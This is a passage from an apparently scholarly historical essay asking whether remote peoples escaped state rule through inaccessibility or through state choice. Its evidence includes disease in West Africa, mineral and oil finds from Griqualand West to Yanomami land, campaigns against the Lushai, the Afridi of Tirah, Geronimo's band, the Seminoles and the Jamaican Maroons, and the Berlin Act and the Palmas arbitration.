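Madagascar was also a kingdom with a capital, and an army that has lost a quarter of its men can still capture a palace. People in refuges often had no capital. To govern their scattered villages, the French would have had to keep troops in the field for years, and they might well have been unable to replace losses like those of 1895 every year. The campaign is strong evidence that fever alone could not save a centralized state, but weaker evidence that it could not protect people without a capital.

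### Closed to whom

High death rates never closed the West African coast to Europeans. *Mortality among European settlers in pre-colonial West Africa* follows employees of the Royal African Company, an English trading firm, between 1683 and 1766 and finds catastrophic death rates, highest among new arrivals. The company kept sending replacements because the trade was worth it. The Niger above the delta was more nearly closed. Europeans got up the river in 1832, but more than four in five of them died, and at that rate no government could have kept European officials there for long.

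European farmers faced a more complete barrier. In 1792 British colonists sailed for Bulama, an island off what is now Guinea-Bissau, and by November 1793 all but nine of the 269 who had left England had died or deserted. Officials in Sierra Leone hoped that clearing and farming the land would reduce fever, as it had in North America, but the local mosquitoes bred under different conditions. Quinine did little to change this. Even in the 1880s and 1890s, about one in twenty officials in Lagos died each year, a rate that a government could tolerate among well-paid volunteers but few families would accept. Fever probably protected West Africans more from losing their land to settlers than from colonial rule.

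African states faced different obstacles. Among troops in Sierra Leone between 1819 and 1836, fevers killed about 410 of every 1,000 Europeans a year but only 2.5 of every 1,000 Africans. A West African king could therefore send soldiers to places where a European regiment would have died within two or three years, and quinine added little to what his army could do. He had trouble with supplies, lost horses, and found that people moved away when his soldiers came. Protection against fevers depended on where a soldier had grown up, so not all Africans had it. When the explorer Henry Morton Stanley crossed the equatorial forest in the late 1880s, his carriers from Zanzibar, Sudan and Somalia died at a higher rate than his European officers.

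Before the partition of Africa, fever might have kept European troops from reaching a remote West African community, and the cost of feeding an army might have stopped a neighbouring king. Both obstacles were smaller for the colonial armies of the 1890s, because they used African soldiers who had survived malaria as children and European treasuries paid for their porters.

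## What happened when remote land turned out to hold resources

A find of diamonds, gold or oil makes land more valuable but no easier to reach. A quick takeover after the find therefore suggests that the state had stayed out by choice, while failed attempts suggest that it could not get in.

### Diamonds in Griqualand West

The Griqua, a people of mainly Khoikhoi and European descent, had moved north out of the Cape Colony and governed themselves near the meeting of the Orange and Vaal rivers. Britain, which ruled the Cape, had shown little interest in the neighboring land. It annexed the territory between the two rivers in 1848 but ceded it six years later to the Boers, farmers of mostly Dutch descent, largely to save money.

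Diamonds were discovered near Hopetown in 1867, according to South African History Online, and fortune-seekers came in large numbers from Europe, North America and Australia. The Transvaal, a Boer republic, claimed the fields in 1870. Diggers led by Stafford Parker, a former British sailor, drove out its officials and declared their own republic that July, according to the site's article on the diggers. The Griqua leader, Nicolaas Waterboer, asked for British protection. On 17 October 1871, a British arbitrator awarded him the fields, ignoring the claims of the Tswana people who lived there. Ten days later, Britain annexed the fields as Griqualand West.

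Britain took the diamond fields four years after the first find and little more than a year after diggers had arrived in large numbers. It needed no new transport. The railway did not reach Kimberley, the main mining town, until 1885, but diamonds are worth so much for their weight that ox-wagons could supply the mines at a profit. This is good evidence that Britain had earlier stayed away by choice. The area was also easy to take, since the country was open and the local ruler had invited the British in.

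The Griqua lost the benefit of their land's minerals. According to the website The British Empire, officials hurried to make the territory a Crown Colony so they could force the Griqua captain to sell his people's mineral rights for £1,000 a year. Griqua anger over land led to a rebellion in 1878, and the Cape Colony absorbed the territory two years later.

### Gold in the Black Hills

The Lakota of the northern Great Plains were much harder to dislodge. From 1866 to 1868 they and their allies fought the US Army over a road to the Montana goldfields, and in one attack they killed a whole detachment of about 80 men. The government abandoned the road and its forts. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, it left the Black Hills to the Sioux, the larger group to which the Lakota belong. The treaty promised them "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation", according to the summary of the US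 Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). No later sale of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. The army at first tried to expel the prospectors, then turned on the Sioux as more miners arrived, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. Custer and more than 200 of his men died at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. Later that year, federal commissioners obtained an agreement under which the Sioux would give up the hills in exchange for food rations. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians, 448 U.S. 371 (1980)*, only about 10 per cent of the adult Sioux men signed, but Congress made the agreement law in 1877.

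The government made peace after a defeat in the 1860s, but after a worse one ten years later it sent reinforcements against the same people in much the same country. Gold is the most obvious reason for the difference, but access had changed a little too. The government had given up little by making peace in 1868, because the first railway across the continent was nearly finished and offered another way to Montana. By 1876 a second line had reached the Missouri River at Bismarck, where the army could use it for supplies. Hunters had also killed so many bison that many Lakota depended on government rations, which officials could threaten to withhold.

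For six years the treaty had restrained the government, and the army's early attempts to remove the miners suggest that officials took it fairly seriously. But restraint was easy while few Americans wanted the hills. After 1874, enforcing the treaty would have meant using soldiers against thousands of their own citizens, year after year. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation. The Sioux have refused the money, which Weaver puts at more than $2 billion in an introduction to extracts from *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

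### Argentina's southern conquest

The grasslands of the Pampas, south and west of Buenos Aires, gradually became more valuable to Argentina as ranchers exported more wool and cattle products. Mapuche, Ranquel and other peoples held much of this land and raided the ranches along its edge.

In August 1878 President Nicolás Avellaneda and his war minister, Julio Roca, asked Congress for the money to clear the land as far as the Río Negro, in northern Patagonia (*Mensaje del presidente Nicolás Avellaneda, ante la Cámara de Diputados*). They expected to gain 15,000 square leagues, roughly 400,000 square kilometres, and estimated the indigenous population at 20,000. That is about one person for every 20 square kilometres. A government that depended on taxing its subjects would have had almost no reason to go there, but ranchers and investors wanted the land without the people.

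Argentina's Congress let investors buy the land before the army had taken it. Its *Ley sobre la línea de fronteras de 1878* (Law 947) authorised 1.6 million pesos for the campaign, to be raised by selling 4,000 bonds at 400 pesos each. Each bond earned 6 per cent a year until the holder exchanged it for a square league (2,500 hectares) of conquered land. The government would hand over land only in lots of four leagues, so the smallest purchase cost 1,600 pesos. At that price, 15,000 leagues would have brought in 6 million pesos, almost four times the campaign's budget. The rise in the land's value had also increased the money available to conquer it, as when a government borrows against a mine.

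Literas and Nagy (2024), in *… a medida que avance la actual línea de fronteras*, use an 1885 map to trace what happened to the land. The government had increased the offer to 5,500 bonds, and the map shows 1,416 lots covering 13.3 million hectares, about the area of Greece. Private owners were acquiring land while the campaigns were still under way. By 1885 about two-thirds of the lots had a named owner, but in the section farthest from the old frontier only about a fifth did. The Drysdales, a family of Scottish merchants, held 265,000 hectares, although the law limited each buyer to 30,000.

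In its own figures, the government gave at least as much weight to defence as to land. The existing frontier needed more than 6,000 soldiers and cost 2.36 million pesos a year. Avellaneda and Roca thought 2,000 men could hold the Río Negro, which was deep and had few crossings, for 0.69 million. The saving of about 1.67 million a year would have repaid the campaign within a year, even without land sales. They had good reason to make the plan look cheap, and later in the same message they gave a saving 200,000 pesos higher. But if they were even roughly right, it cost Argentina more to leave these people outside its rule than to conquer them. Avellaneda and Roca also wanted to forestall Chile, which claimed Patagonia.

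The motive was old. Spanish officials had proposed the same river line in the eighteenth century, and the Congreso Nacional's *Ley de ocupación de tierras de 1867* had ordered the army to occupy it. The delay might suggest that Argentina could not reach the river until it had better weapons and communications. Several officers who fought on the frontier credited the Remington, a breech-loading rifle they used against horsemen armed mainly with lances.

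The dates support this only in part. Argentina bought its first Remingtons in about 1872 and used them first against a rebellion in the province of Entre Ríos. Army inventories still listed muzzle-loading guns in 1876 and 1877, and the Remington became the standard rifle only in 1881. The telegraph had not yet reached the Río Negro during the 1879 campaign. Hodge (1984) notes in *The Role of the Telegraph in the Consolidation and Expansion* that a courier had to carry a dispatch from the campaign to the end of the line near Bahía Blanca.

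Other wars probably explain more of the delay. In 1867 Argentina was fighting Paraguay, and several revolts followed. Avellaneda and Roca write that suppressing one rebel leader, Ricardo López Jordán, cost the treasury 14 million pesos, nearly nine times the 1.6 million they were requesting for the frontier. The state could probably have found that smaller sum for the Pampas, but its rulers put their own survival first. By 1878 those wars were over, the army had better horses, and an advance of the frontier two years earlier had pushed the raiders onto drier pasture. The rifles made victory easier, but the army might well have won without them. Rising land values best explain why investors paid for the campaign, and the end of the other wars best explains its timing.

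The campaigns lasted until 1885. By one common estimate, the troops killed more than 1,000 people and drove more than 15,000 from their land. Historians interviewed by the news agency Pressenza believe that at least 3,000 prisoners passed through a camp on the island of Martín García. Avellaneda and Roca had proposed setting aside 130 square leagues for those who submitted, less than 1 per cent of the land they planned to take.

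### Oil under Waorani land

The Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon kept outsiders away for centuries, often by spearing them. Shell began looking for oil in the region in 1937 and left around 1950. Waorani had killed some of its workers, but the company had also failed to find enough oil to be worth producing, so its departure does not show that the Waorani drove it out.

Missionaries ended the Waorani's isolation before anyone found a commercial oilfield. Waorani men killed five missionaries in 1956, but in 1958 missionaries from the Summer Institute of Linguistics, an American Bible-translation organisation, made lasting contact. *Waorani Evangelization and Cultural Violence in Ecuador* (2025) concludes that Waorani collective memory includes both the trauma of this period and resistance to it. The big oil find came in 1967. Kimerling (2013), in *Oil, Contact, and Conservation in the Amazon*,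 attributes it to subsidiaries of Texaco and Gulf, and *El debilitamiento de la capacidad democratica* dates the oil boom to 1972.

According to Minority Rights Group, the government created a protectorate of 16,000 hectares for the Waorani in 1969 and later expanded their territory to 612,650 hectares. Missionaries had encouraged scattered groups to settle in the protectorate, which left much of the surrounding forest open to oil crews. The state became far more interested in the region within a few years of the oil find. But the region had also become easier to reach, because aircraft had improved since Shell's first surveys and the missionaries had already made the most dangerous journeys, so the case is weaker evidence of earlier indifference than the diamond fields are.

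The oil companies wanted only the Waorani's absence or cooperation, but the industry changed how they lived. The Canadian research centre CERLAC reports that colonists followed the oil roads to the best land, game disappeared and spills killed fish. In 1987 a bishop, Alejandro Labaca, and a nun, Inés Arango, hoped to make contact with an isolated Waorani band before the oil crews did. They took a helicopter to a spot near the band, whose members speared them both.

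Other Waorani cooperated with the oil industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil and Native Culture Find a Way to Mix in Ecuador* (1994) reports that Maxus Energy, a Texas company, sponsored a school and employed 36 Waorani at a time to watch for damage along its new road, paying each about $260 for 22 days' work. Minority Rights Group estimates that there are about 3,000 Waorani, several times as many as at first contact. It adds that some have rejected outsiders and moved deeper into the forest.

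### Gold miners among the Yanomami

About 30,000 Yanomami live in the forests of northern Brazil, and more live across the border in Venezuela. In the late 1980s as many as 40,000 freelance gold miners entered their land in Brazil, most of them by light aircraft. The Brazilian military had recently extended a runway at Paapiu, in the middle of the territory, as part of a programme to secure the border, and the miners took it over. Because access had improved at about the time the rush began, it is hard to say how many miners would have come without the runway.

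The miners did most of their damage unintentionally. Some carried malaria parasites, and the pits they dug filled with water where mosquitoes bred. Many upland villages had known little malaria before, so their adults lacked the protection that kept West African soldiers alive. The miners also used mercury to collect fine gold. It washed into the rivers, where microbes converted it into a compound that builds up in fish and in the people who eat them. Most estimates put the Yanomami death toll from the first rush above 1,000, out of perhaps 10,000 then living in Brazil. Miners also killed people deliberately, though far fewer than died of disease. In 1993 they murdered 16 people from the village of Haximu, which Brazilian courts treated as genocide.

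Brazil expelled most of the miners in the early 1990s and in 1992 recognised a Yanomami territory of about 9.6 million hectares, slightly larger than Portugal. Miners returned in large numbers in the late 2010s, and by 2022 there were perhaps 20,000. The health ministry declared an emergency in January 2023 because of malnutrition and malaria. In 2024 Fiocruz, Brazil's public health institute, reported mercury in the hair of all of the nearly 300 people it had tested in nine Yanomami villages. By 2025 the government said it had cut the area of illegal mining by more than 90 per cent, but mercury already in the rivers can stay for many years.

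Illegal gold mining brought Brazil's treasury little revenue, but it was worthwhile for a miner who expected his share of the gold to cover his flight and food. Private individuals can therefore overrun a refuge long before any government finds it worth governing, and they do not need an army if the inhabitants have no resistance to the newcomers' diseases.

### Resources that stayed out of reach

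Some states knew of a resource and still failed to get it. The Qing fought for years over the camphor forests of Dakekan and gave up. Spain considered the Río Negro line a century before Argentina occupied it, and Avellaneda and Roca partly blamed the delay on the colonial government's inadequate means.

An earlier failure looks even more like a result of inaccessibility. In 1569 Portugal, expecting great riches, sent Francisco Barreto with about 1,000 men to take the gold mines of Mutapa, a kingdom south of the Zambezi River. Disease killed Barreto and most of his men before they could reach the mines. His successor took a different route to the goldfields of Manica and found people there digging hard for small amounts of gold. The Portuguese then had less reason to send another large army, so the low yield also protected the land in later years.

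Failures like this may have been more common than the famous cases suggest, because historians write far more about finds that led to a war or an annexation. Suppose prospectors found something valuable in 100 refuges and states took over 20 of them. If historians described all 20 takeovers but only 4 of the other 80 finds, the takeover rate would appear to be 83 per cent (20 of 24) instead of 20 per cent. The missing cases could include deposits too small to mine, ores too heavy to carry out, and places whose inhabitants drove the prospectors away.

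These cases are also biased because people tend to find resources in places that outsiders can already enter, which makes a quick takeover more likely. Custer's expedition could report gold in the Black Hills because the army could already march there, and oil companies could drill only where they could bring in a rig. Places that no prospector could enter produced no finds, so this test is least informative about the refuges that were hardest to reach.

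## Military campaigns against refuges that offered no revenue

A state might send an army against a refuge with no ore and hardly anyone to tax if the people there raided their neighbours or sheltered runaways. Such campaigns rarely earned back what they cost. They show how much a state would spend, and how far it could get, when the threat from a refuge (*T*) was almost its only reason to go there.

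Many of these campaigns were punitive expeditions, in which a government sent troops into a place to punish its people and then withdrew. The troops usually burned villages and grain stores, drove off livestock, and demanded fines, hostages or the return of captives. As in the invented example of yearly raids, such expeditions can be more profitable for a state than governing the place.

### Lushai and Tirah

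The Lushai, now usually called Mizo, lived in steep, forested hills between Bengal, Assam and Burma. In January 1871 raiders from the hills attacked tea gardens in Cachar, where British planters had been clearing land towards the foot of the hills. The raiders killed a planter, James Winchester, and carried off his six-year-old daughter Mary. Late that year the government of India sent in two columns, each with about 1,500 infantry and a long train of porters. The troops recovered the girl and other captives, burned villages that resisted, and took fines in guns and livestock. They had left the hills by March 1872, before the rains.

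The government left no officials or garrison behind. It strengthened its posts along the edge of the hills and soon made rules about which of its own subjects could cross. Raids were few for more than a decade. In 1888, however, raiders killed a British survey officer, and after further expeditions the troops stayed and Britain annexed the hills. The hills were no richer than before, but they had lain between two British provinces since Britain took Upper Burma in 1886, and the government wanted routes through them. The new garrisons survived risings in 1890 and 1892. Holding the hills was evidently harder than raiding them, but Britain was able to do it once it had a reason, so its departure in 1872 looks like a choice.

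Tirah is a group of high valleys south-west of the Khyber Pass, in what is now Pakistan, where the Afridi and Orakzai lived outside British administration. The British paid the Afridi to keep the pass open. In August 1897, during a wider rising along the frontier, Afridi fighters captured the forts in the pass. General William Lockhart invaded Tirah that October with about 35,000 soldiers and nearly 20,000 non-combatants. His troops reached the central valley, which no British army had entered before, and burned houses and grain. They left in December as winter set in, under fire from Afridi marksmen. More than 1,000 of the force were killed or wounded. By the spring of 1898 the Afridi had agreed to hand over rifles and pay fines, and the government resumed paying them to guard the pass but appointed nobody to administer Tirah.

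The army withdrew when it did because of winter, but that does not explain why no garrison returned in the spring. A permanent garrison might have needed a large part of Lockhart's army every year, and revenue from the valleys could have covered very little of the cost. The government of India could raise 35,000 men for one winter, but it is unclear whether it could have kept them there indefinitely. The Tirah campaign is therefore much better evidence that Britain could raid the region than that it could have governed it.

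### The pursuit of Geronimo

In March 1886 the Apache leader Geronimo agreed to surrender to the US Army, then changed his mind and fled into the mountains along the Mexican border. Fewer than 40 people went with him, about half of them women and children. The US Army is usually said to have sent 5,000 troops after them, around a fifth of its soldiers, and Mexico deployed thousands more.

That is about 130 American soldiers for each Apache, but most of the soldiers were guarding ranches, water holes and mountain passes. Much smaller columns chased the group for months, sometimes capturing its horses and supplies but never the people. Two Apache men who worked for the army, Kayitah and Martine, finally found the camp and brought in a lieutenant whom Geronimo knew. The lieutenant persuaded the group to surrender, which it did on 4 September.

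The United States pursued Geronimo for security rather than revenue. His group had killed settlers on both sides of the border, and officials feared that more Apaches would leave their reservation to join him. The government then deported several hundred other Chiricahua, Geronimo's people, to Florida as prisoners. Most of them had been living quietly on the reservation, and some, including Kayitah and Martine, had worked for the army. Their removal makes little sense as punishment, but it left no Chiricahua community in Arizona from which another group could break out.

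### The Second Seminole War

The United States fought a much longer war against the Seminoles of Florida. They descended mostly from Creek people who had moved south in the eighteenth century. Hundreds of Black Seminoles lived among them, many of them runaway slaves or their descendants. The government wanted to move them all west of the Mississippi. On 28 December 1835, Seminoles killed the government's agent and all but three of a column of 108 soldiers (Hobbs 2013, *The Second Seminole War*). The war lasted until August 1842.

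Historians estimate that the Second Seminole War cost $30 million to $40 million, though nobody seems to have done a full accounting. The United States had acquired all of Florida for $5 million, paid by settling claims against Spain. The regular army recorded 1,466 deaths, mostly from disease. By the end of 1843 the government had shipped 3,824 people west, at a cost of very roughly $8,000 to $10,000 each.

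Demand for farmland accounts for little of this spending, at least in the south of the peninsula. General Thomas Jesup, who commanded in Florida from December 1836 to May 1838, wrote to the War Department in February 1838 that removing the Seminoles when nobody needed their land for farming had been a mistake. Slavery was a more important reason for the spending. Early in 1836 the Seminoles and their black allies attacked sugar plantations on the east coast, and many of the slaves there escaped during the fighting. According to Florida Memory, the online collection of the state's archives, plantation owners saw runaways among the Seminoles as the main cause of the war, and finding and destroying the Black Seminoles' towns was one of Jesup's chief aims at the start.

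President Van Buren's *Message from the President of the United States* (1838) gave the Senate Jesup's own account of his campaign. Prisoners had told Jesup that slaves had agreed before the war to fight alongside the Seminoles. He therefore demanded that the Seminoles give up all the black people living with them so that he could send them out of Florida.

His columns marched through almost the whole peninsula but found it much easier to enter the swamps than to catch anyone there. An Alabama battalion destroyed several villages and often came across fresh trails, but took only one prisoner. In the Everglades, soldiers had to lay their muskets and cartridge boxes in light boats and push the boats through mud for miles to reach an island where Seminoles were camped. They attacked and scattered the Seminoles but were then "unable to find or follow them".

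In the biggest battle of the war, on Christmas Day 1837, Colonel Zachary Taylor led 800 men against about 400 Seminoles on the shore of Lake Okeechobee. Twenty-six of his men died. Jesup called the battle a complete victory, but the Seminoles had retreated across the lake, and *The Indians Are Scattering* (Rizzi, 2015) notes that Taylor had no boats to follow them.

In early February 1838 General Abraham Eustis urged Jesup to end the war by leaving the Seminoles in southern Florida. Colonel David Twiggs and other senior officers gave Jesup the same advice the next day. According to Jesup, they argued that the army could gain no decided advantage while the Seminoles stayed in the swamps. Jesup agreed and arranged a truce while he asked Washington for permission. Several hundred people camped near his fort to wait for the answer. The Secretary of War, Joel Poinsett, refused, and Jesup ordered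 his troops to seize the camp. They took 513 prisoners in three days.

Jesup credited the truce with the "peaceable surrender" of between 1,100 and 1,200 people, a phrase that makes what happened at the camp sound more voluntary than it was. They made up more than half of the 1,978 people his army took between September 1837 and his departure. He doubted that any other course would have killed or captured twenty warriors. He was answering critics, so he had good reason to make the country sound impossible to fight in. But he had little to gain by admitting that he had wanted to leave the Seminoles in Florida, since the public there wanted them gone. His figures also partly support him, because the army captured more people by inviting them to talks and then seizing them than by searching for them, although the method ruined his reputation.

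Later commanders brought canoes and guides. In December 1840 Colonel William Harney took 90 men into the Everglades, guided by a man who had escaped from the camp of Chakaika, a chief whose men had burned the settlement of Indian Key that August. Harney's soldiers surprised the camp, killed Chakaika and, according to Hobbs, hung him up as a warning to other Seminoles. A year later a naval lieutenant, John McLaughlin, led 200 men through the same swamps for more than two months in search of another leader, Sam Jones, but never caught him.

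Colonel William Worth, who took command in May 1841, sent out patrols of twenty men throughout the summer. Many of his soldiers fell sick, but the Seminoles had to grow their food in summer, and the patrols destroyed their fields. Worth paid one chief, Coacoochee, $8,000 to bring in his people. Hobbs writes that Worth's troops captured or killed few people but wore down the Seminoles' supplies, and group after group surrendered.

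### Why the army stopped at a few hundred

On 5 February 1842 Worth asked to end the war. The Secretary of War put the question to a council, where only Jesup agreed. Three months later President John Tyler ended the war anyway. A library catalogue's summary of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Indian hostilities in Florida* (1842) attributes his decision to the expense of pursuing the few Indians still under arms. In the message itself, Tyler put their number at no more than 240, including about 80 warriors. He argued that their small number made them harder to find, and that taking them by force would be impracticable except by the most expensive means.

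Suppose an army spends $100,000 a month and its patrols find one in twenty of the people still in hiding each month. The spending is close to what the war in Florida cost in 1841, which was $93,300 a month on top of the regular soldiers' pay. If *N* people are left, the army spends $100,000 divided by 0.05 × *N*, or $2 million divided by *N*, for each person it finds, so the cost per person rises as fewer people remain.

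| People still in hiding | Found in a month | Cost of finding each |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 200 | $500 |
| 1,000 | 50 | $2,000 |
| 300 | 15 | about $6,700 |
| 40 | 2 | $50,000 |

The cost of capturing each person rises as fewer remain, even if the survivors are no better at hiding than the people already caught. They probably are better, which would make the last captures even more expensive, though prisoners who agree to act as guides reduce the cost. Meanwhile, the harm each remaining person can do stays about the same, or falls if small groups stop raiding, so at some point the state does best to stop.

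The reasons for stopping changed during the war. Jesup and his officers wanted to stop in 1838 because they could not catch the Seminoles, when well over a thousand were still free. Tyler stopped in 1842 because catching the last few hundred would cost more than it was worth. He had a choice, since most of the council had wanted to carry on. The federal government was then spending roughly $25 million to $35 million in most years, so a war that cost about $5 million a year was a heavy but bearable expense. Tyler's *Special Message* of 16 May, sent less than a week after his message about costs, described Florida as "a country presenting every imaginable difficulty". However, he was asking the Senate to honour the troops, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulty.

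Hobbs argues instead that the government's real aim was security on its southern border, and that it could stop once the Seminoles were few and had no foreign allies. The smaller numbers surely mattered. The loss of foreign allies explains the timing less well, because by Hobbs's own account Britain and Spain had officially stopped supporting the Seminoles before the war began.

Congress also found a cheaper way to hold the land. A petition from about 1841, Florida Memory's *Memorial to Congress Suggesting a New Strategy to Defeat the Seminoles*, had asked for armed settlers in a string of fortified settlements. The Armed Occupation Act of August 1842 gave 160 acres to settlers "able to bear arms" (quoted by the news site ICT). By the end of 1843 the government had registered 1,317 grants. The settlers bore part of the cost of control in exchange for land, and the army could withdraw.

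The government tried again in the 1850s. The Third Seminole War ended in 1858, when the chief Billy Bowlegs accepted payment and went west with about 160 people. Between 100 and 200 stayed in the swamps, and their descendants live in Florida today. Two wars and large bribes had failed to clear the Everglades completely, which is some evidence that the government could not reach the last group. But the United States spent far less on removing them than it could have raised, so this is far from proof.

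### The Maroon treaties of 1739

In Jamaica the government formally recognised a refuge after failing to destroy it. The Maroons were communities of escaped slaves and their descendants. Some lived in the Cockpit Country, a maze of steep limestone hollows in the west of the island, and others in the Blue Mountains in the east. They raided plantations, and slaves ran away to join them. The Maroons probably numbered no more than two thousand, but slaves outnumbered white people in the colony by about ten to one, and planters feared that the Maroons' example would start a general revolt.

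During the 1730s, militia and British regulars repeatedly marched into the mountains. They captured Nanny Town, the main settlement in the Blue Mountains, more than once but could not hold it. In 1739 the governor, Edward Trelawny, made peace with Cudjoe, who led the western Maroons, and a few months later with the eastern Maroons. The treaties recognised the Maroons' freedom. Cudjoe's people also received 1,500 acres and the right to hunt outside the settled districts. In return, the Maroons agreed to hand back future runaways, to help put down slave revolts, and to let white officials live among them.

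Jamaica is a better example of inaccessibility than Florida. The colony badly wanted to destroy the Maroon towns, tried for years, and kept failing. But Britain could have sent more regiments, and its commanders knew that fever killed many new arrivals. The treaty also gave the planters much of what they had fought for. Their main fear had been that slaves would flee to the mountains, and under the treaty the Maroons would return those who did.

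The colonial government held back only as long as it thought the Maroons harmless. When one western community, Trelawny Town, took up arms in 1795, the government sent several thousand troops against it and brought in tracking dogs from Cuba. The Trelawny Town Maroons surrendered, believing they would be allowed to stay in Jamaica, but the governor deported more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia. The Maroon communities that had stayed out of the fighting kept their land.

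### Why armies went in and then left

Most of these governments wanted some combination of stopping raids, taking revenge, deterring other people, and closing a refuge for fleeing slaves and subjects. These motives are easier to tell apart by what it took to satisfy a government than by what its officials said at the time.

A government that wants to stop raids can leave when the raids stop, as Britain did in the Lushai hills in 1872. One that wants revenge may need only to burn a village or kill a chief. But a government that wants to deter others may have reason to spend far more on fighting a group than the group could cost it, if many people might follow the group's example. That helps explain why the United States hunted fewer than 40 Apaches in 1886 after leaving some 300 Seminoles alone in 1842. Geronimo's group was still raiding, and hundreds of Chiricahua on the reservation might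 have done the same. The remaining Seminoles had mostly withdrawn to the far south, where few other people were left to imitate them.

Closing a refuge is harder, because it continues to attract people even when its inhabitants are peaceful. The state must either remove the inhabitants or get them to turn newcomers away. The United States had largely removed them from Florida by the time it stopped fighting. About 800 of the people it had shipped west by 1843 were Black Seminoles. In *Letter from John C. Casey about Seminoles still in Florida, February 1851*, an army officer's reply to questions from his superiors, Casey counts fewer than ten black people still living with the Seminoles. Hundreds of Seminoles remained, but the planters no longer had their strongest reason for wanting the war.

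Of these aims, only closing a refuge requires a state to govern anyone. That is the main reason armies left after burning villages, even where they could go almost anywhere, as the British could in Tirah and Jesup could in Florida. Being hard to catch helped the people in a refuge more than being hard to reach. Jesup complained that other American generals had only had to beat their enemies, while he had "to go into an unexplored wilderness and catch them".

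Hiding did not keep the Seminoles unharmed, because the army could still find their fields. By July 1838 Jesup's troops had destroyed their villages and taken or killed their cattle, and he wrote that the small bands still in hiding had nothing of value left but their rifles. Many of those who surrendered during Worth's command did so because they were hungry. A government that wanted them dead rather than moved west might have kept burning crops and waited.

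### The people no army went after

Governments keep records of the people they fight. Ministers ask legislatures for money, generals write reports like Jesup's to defend their conduct, and clerks count prisoners. Remote people who raided nobody and took in no runaways gave officials little reason to write anything down. A history based on military archives will therefore overstate how often states pursued poor and remote people. It will also make a threat look like the usual reason for contact, because the people who posed none are missing from the records.

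Officials also lost track of some of the people they had fought. Worth reported in November 1843 that about 300 Seminoles remained in Florida, including 95 warriors. Casey gives a total of about 450 for 1851, including about 110 warriors. If both men were right, the population had grown by more than 5 per cent a year, faster than births alone are likely to explain. Worth had probably missed some people, most likely women and children, since the number of warriors rose much less. Casey adds that nearly all the Seminoles opposed leaving on any terms, and that until recently their law had punished anyone who proposed it with death.

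## Legal claims and administrative records of land that was owned but not governed

Governments wrote a good deal about remote land when another government wanted it, because they had to show that it was theirs. The resulting treaties, court cases and budgets record how much they thought they had to do there. By 1900 European states had paper sovereignty over much of Africa, where other states recognised their claims to land they did not govern. *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa* cites the historian Catherine Coquery-Vidrovitch, who found that colonial penetration had barely begun at the start of the twentieth century.

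### What the Berlin Act required

Fourteen governments signed the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* in February 1885. Most of it concerns trade and navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and only two of its 38 articles deal with how a state could acquire land. Under Article 34, a government that took new land on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there (where local rulers formally stayed in place under a foreign power), had to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Article 35 required a government to establish enough authority in the coastal regions it occupied to protect existing rights and, where the signatories had agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit. This is a version of effective occupation, the legal idea that a state must exercise some authority in a territory to claim it.

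These duties were light. They applied only to new occupations on the coasts, most of which European governments had already claimed. Article 35 also left out protectorates, although Article 34 mentioned them. Britain had pressed for this omission, which allowed a government to declare a protectorate, notify the other signatories and owe nothing more under these two articles. Even where Article 35 applied, a customs post and a small garrison at the port might satisfy it, since it did not require a government to tax or administer the inhabitants.

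Germany, which had only just begun to acquire African colonies, wanted a stricter rule than France did, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*. This is unsurprising, because a strict rule threatens governments with old, vague claims more than it threatens newcomers. According to the same page, European governments later claimed land in the interior without showing that they had occupied it.

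Governments divided much of the interior through bilateral treaties. In 1890 Britain accepted French influence over a huge area of the Sahara. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, told the House of Lords that it was what farmers would call "very light" land. He seems to have given up the desert because he thought it worthless, but he was defending a concession to a rival and had good reason to belittle the land.

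### Agreements that made land cheap to hold

Herbst thinks rulers in Africa used such agreements to reduce the cost of holding land. He calls boundaries perhaps the critical foundation on which African leaders, colonial and independent, built their states. In his article, he describes the boundary system as a rational response to the continent's demography and ethnic make-up. This helps explain why most borders have hardly moved since the late 1800s, although nearly everyone agrees they are arbitrary.

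In 1897 and 1898 Britain and France both claimed Borgu, on what is now the border between Nigeria and Benin, and each sent troops to raise its flag in villages close to the other's posts. Neither wanted to lose the land for lack of a garrison, even though the Berlin Act did not require one so far inland. Once they settled the boundary in June 1898, neither needed soldiers there to keep the other out. The agreement saved money by reducing the danger from a rival, which, as with Tilly's buffer zones, had been a reason to pay for posts in places that yielded little.

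The text of the Act supports Herbst only in part. It set no standard of control for the interior. Colonial governments instead made their claims there easy to maintain by agreeing on borders over several decades. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* finds that the frontiers of earlier African states directly affected 62 per cent of the borders between pairs of countries. It disputes the common view that the Berlin conference was pivotal and that Europeans drew the borders from their capitals without African input. European negotiators used treaties with African rulers to support their claims, which gave those rulers some influence. People without a ruler who could sign a treaty presumably had less.

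The legal historian Antony Anghie raises a deeper objection. Craven's *Between law and history* reports Anghie's view that the conference "transformed Africa into a conceptual terra nullius", or land belonging to nobody, by subordinating African claims to sovereignty. If he is right, Herbst's account leaves out part of why the land was easy to claim. A European government needed only the consent of its European rivals and could ignore the objections of the people who lived there. Low population density did not require this rule. Governments could still have recognised African peoples as the owners of their land, which would have made it far harder to claim.

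Herbst could accept this, since his argument is about what the rules did for rulers, whether or not they were just. But it limits what paper sovereignty can show about refuges. A line on a European map records an agreement about which Europeans would stay out. It is not evidence that the government on either side had considered the inhabitants and decided to leave them alone.

### How little the courts asked for

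International courts later had to decide what a government must have done to own remote land. Palmas, or Miangas, is a small, isolated island between Mindanao in the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898 by a treaty whose boundaries included Palmas. After the American general Leonard Wood landed there in 1906, the United States learned that the Netherlands also claimed the island. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, where the Swiss lawyer Max Huber decided it in April 1928.

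The United States argued that Spain had discovered the island and that the island belonged geographically to the Philippines. Huber ruled that discovery gave at most an "inchoate title", an incomplete claim that a government had to complete by effective occupation, and that being close to an island gave no title to it. He held that title depended on the continuous and peaceful display of authority. He reasoned that a state with the exclusive right to act in a territory also has a duty to protect the rights of other states and their citizens there, which it can't do if it never acts.

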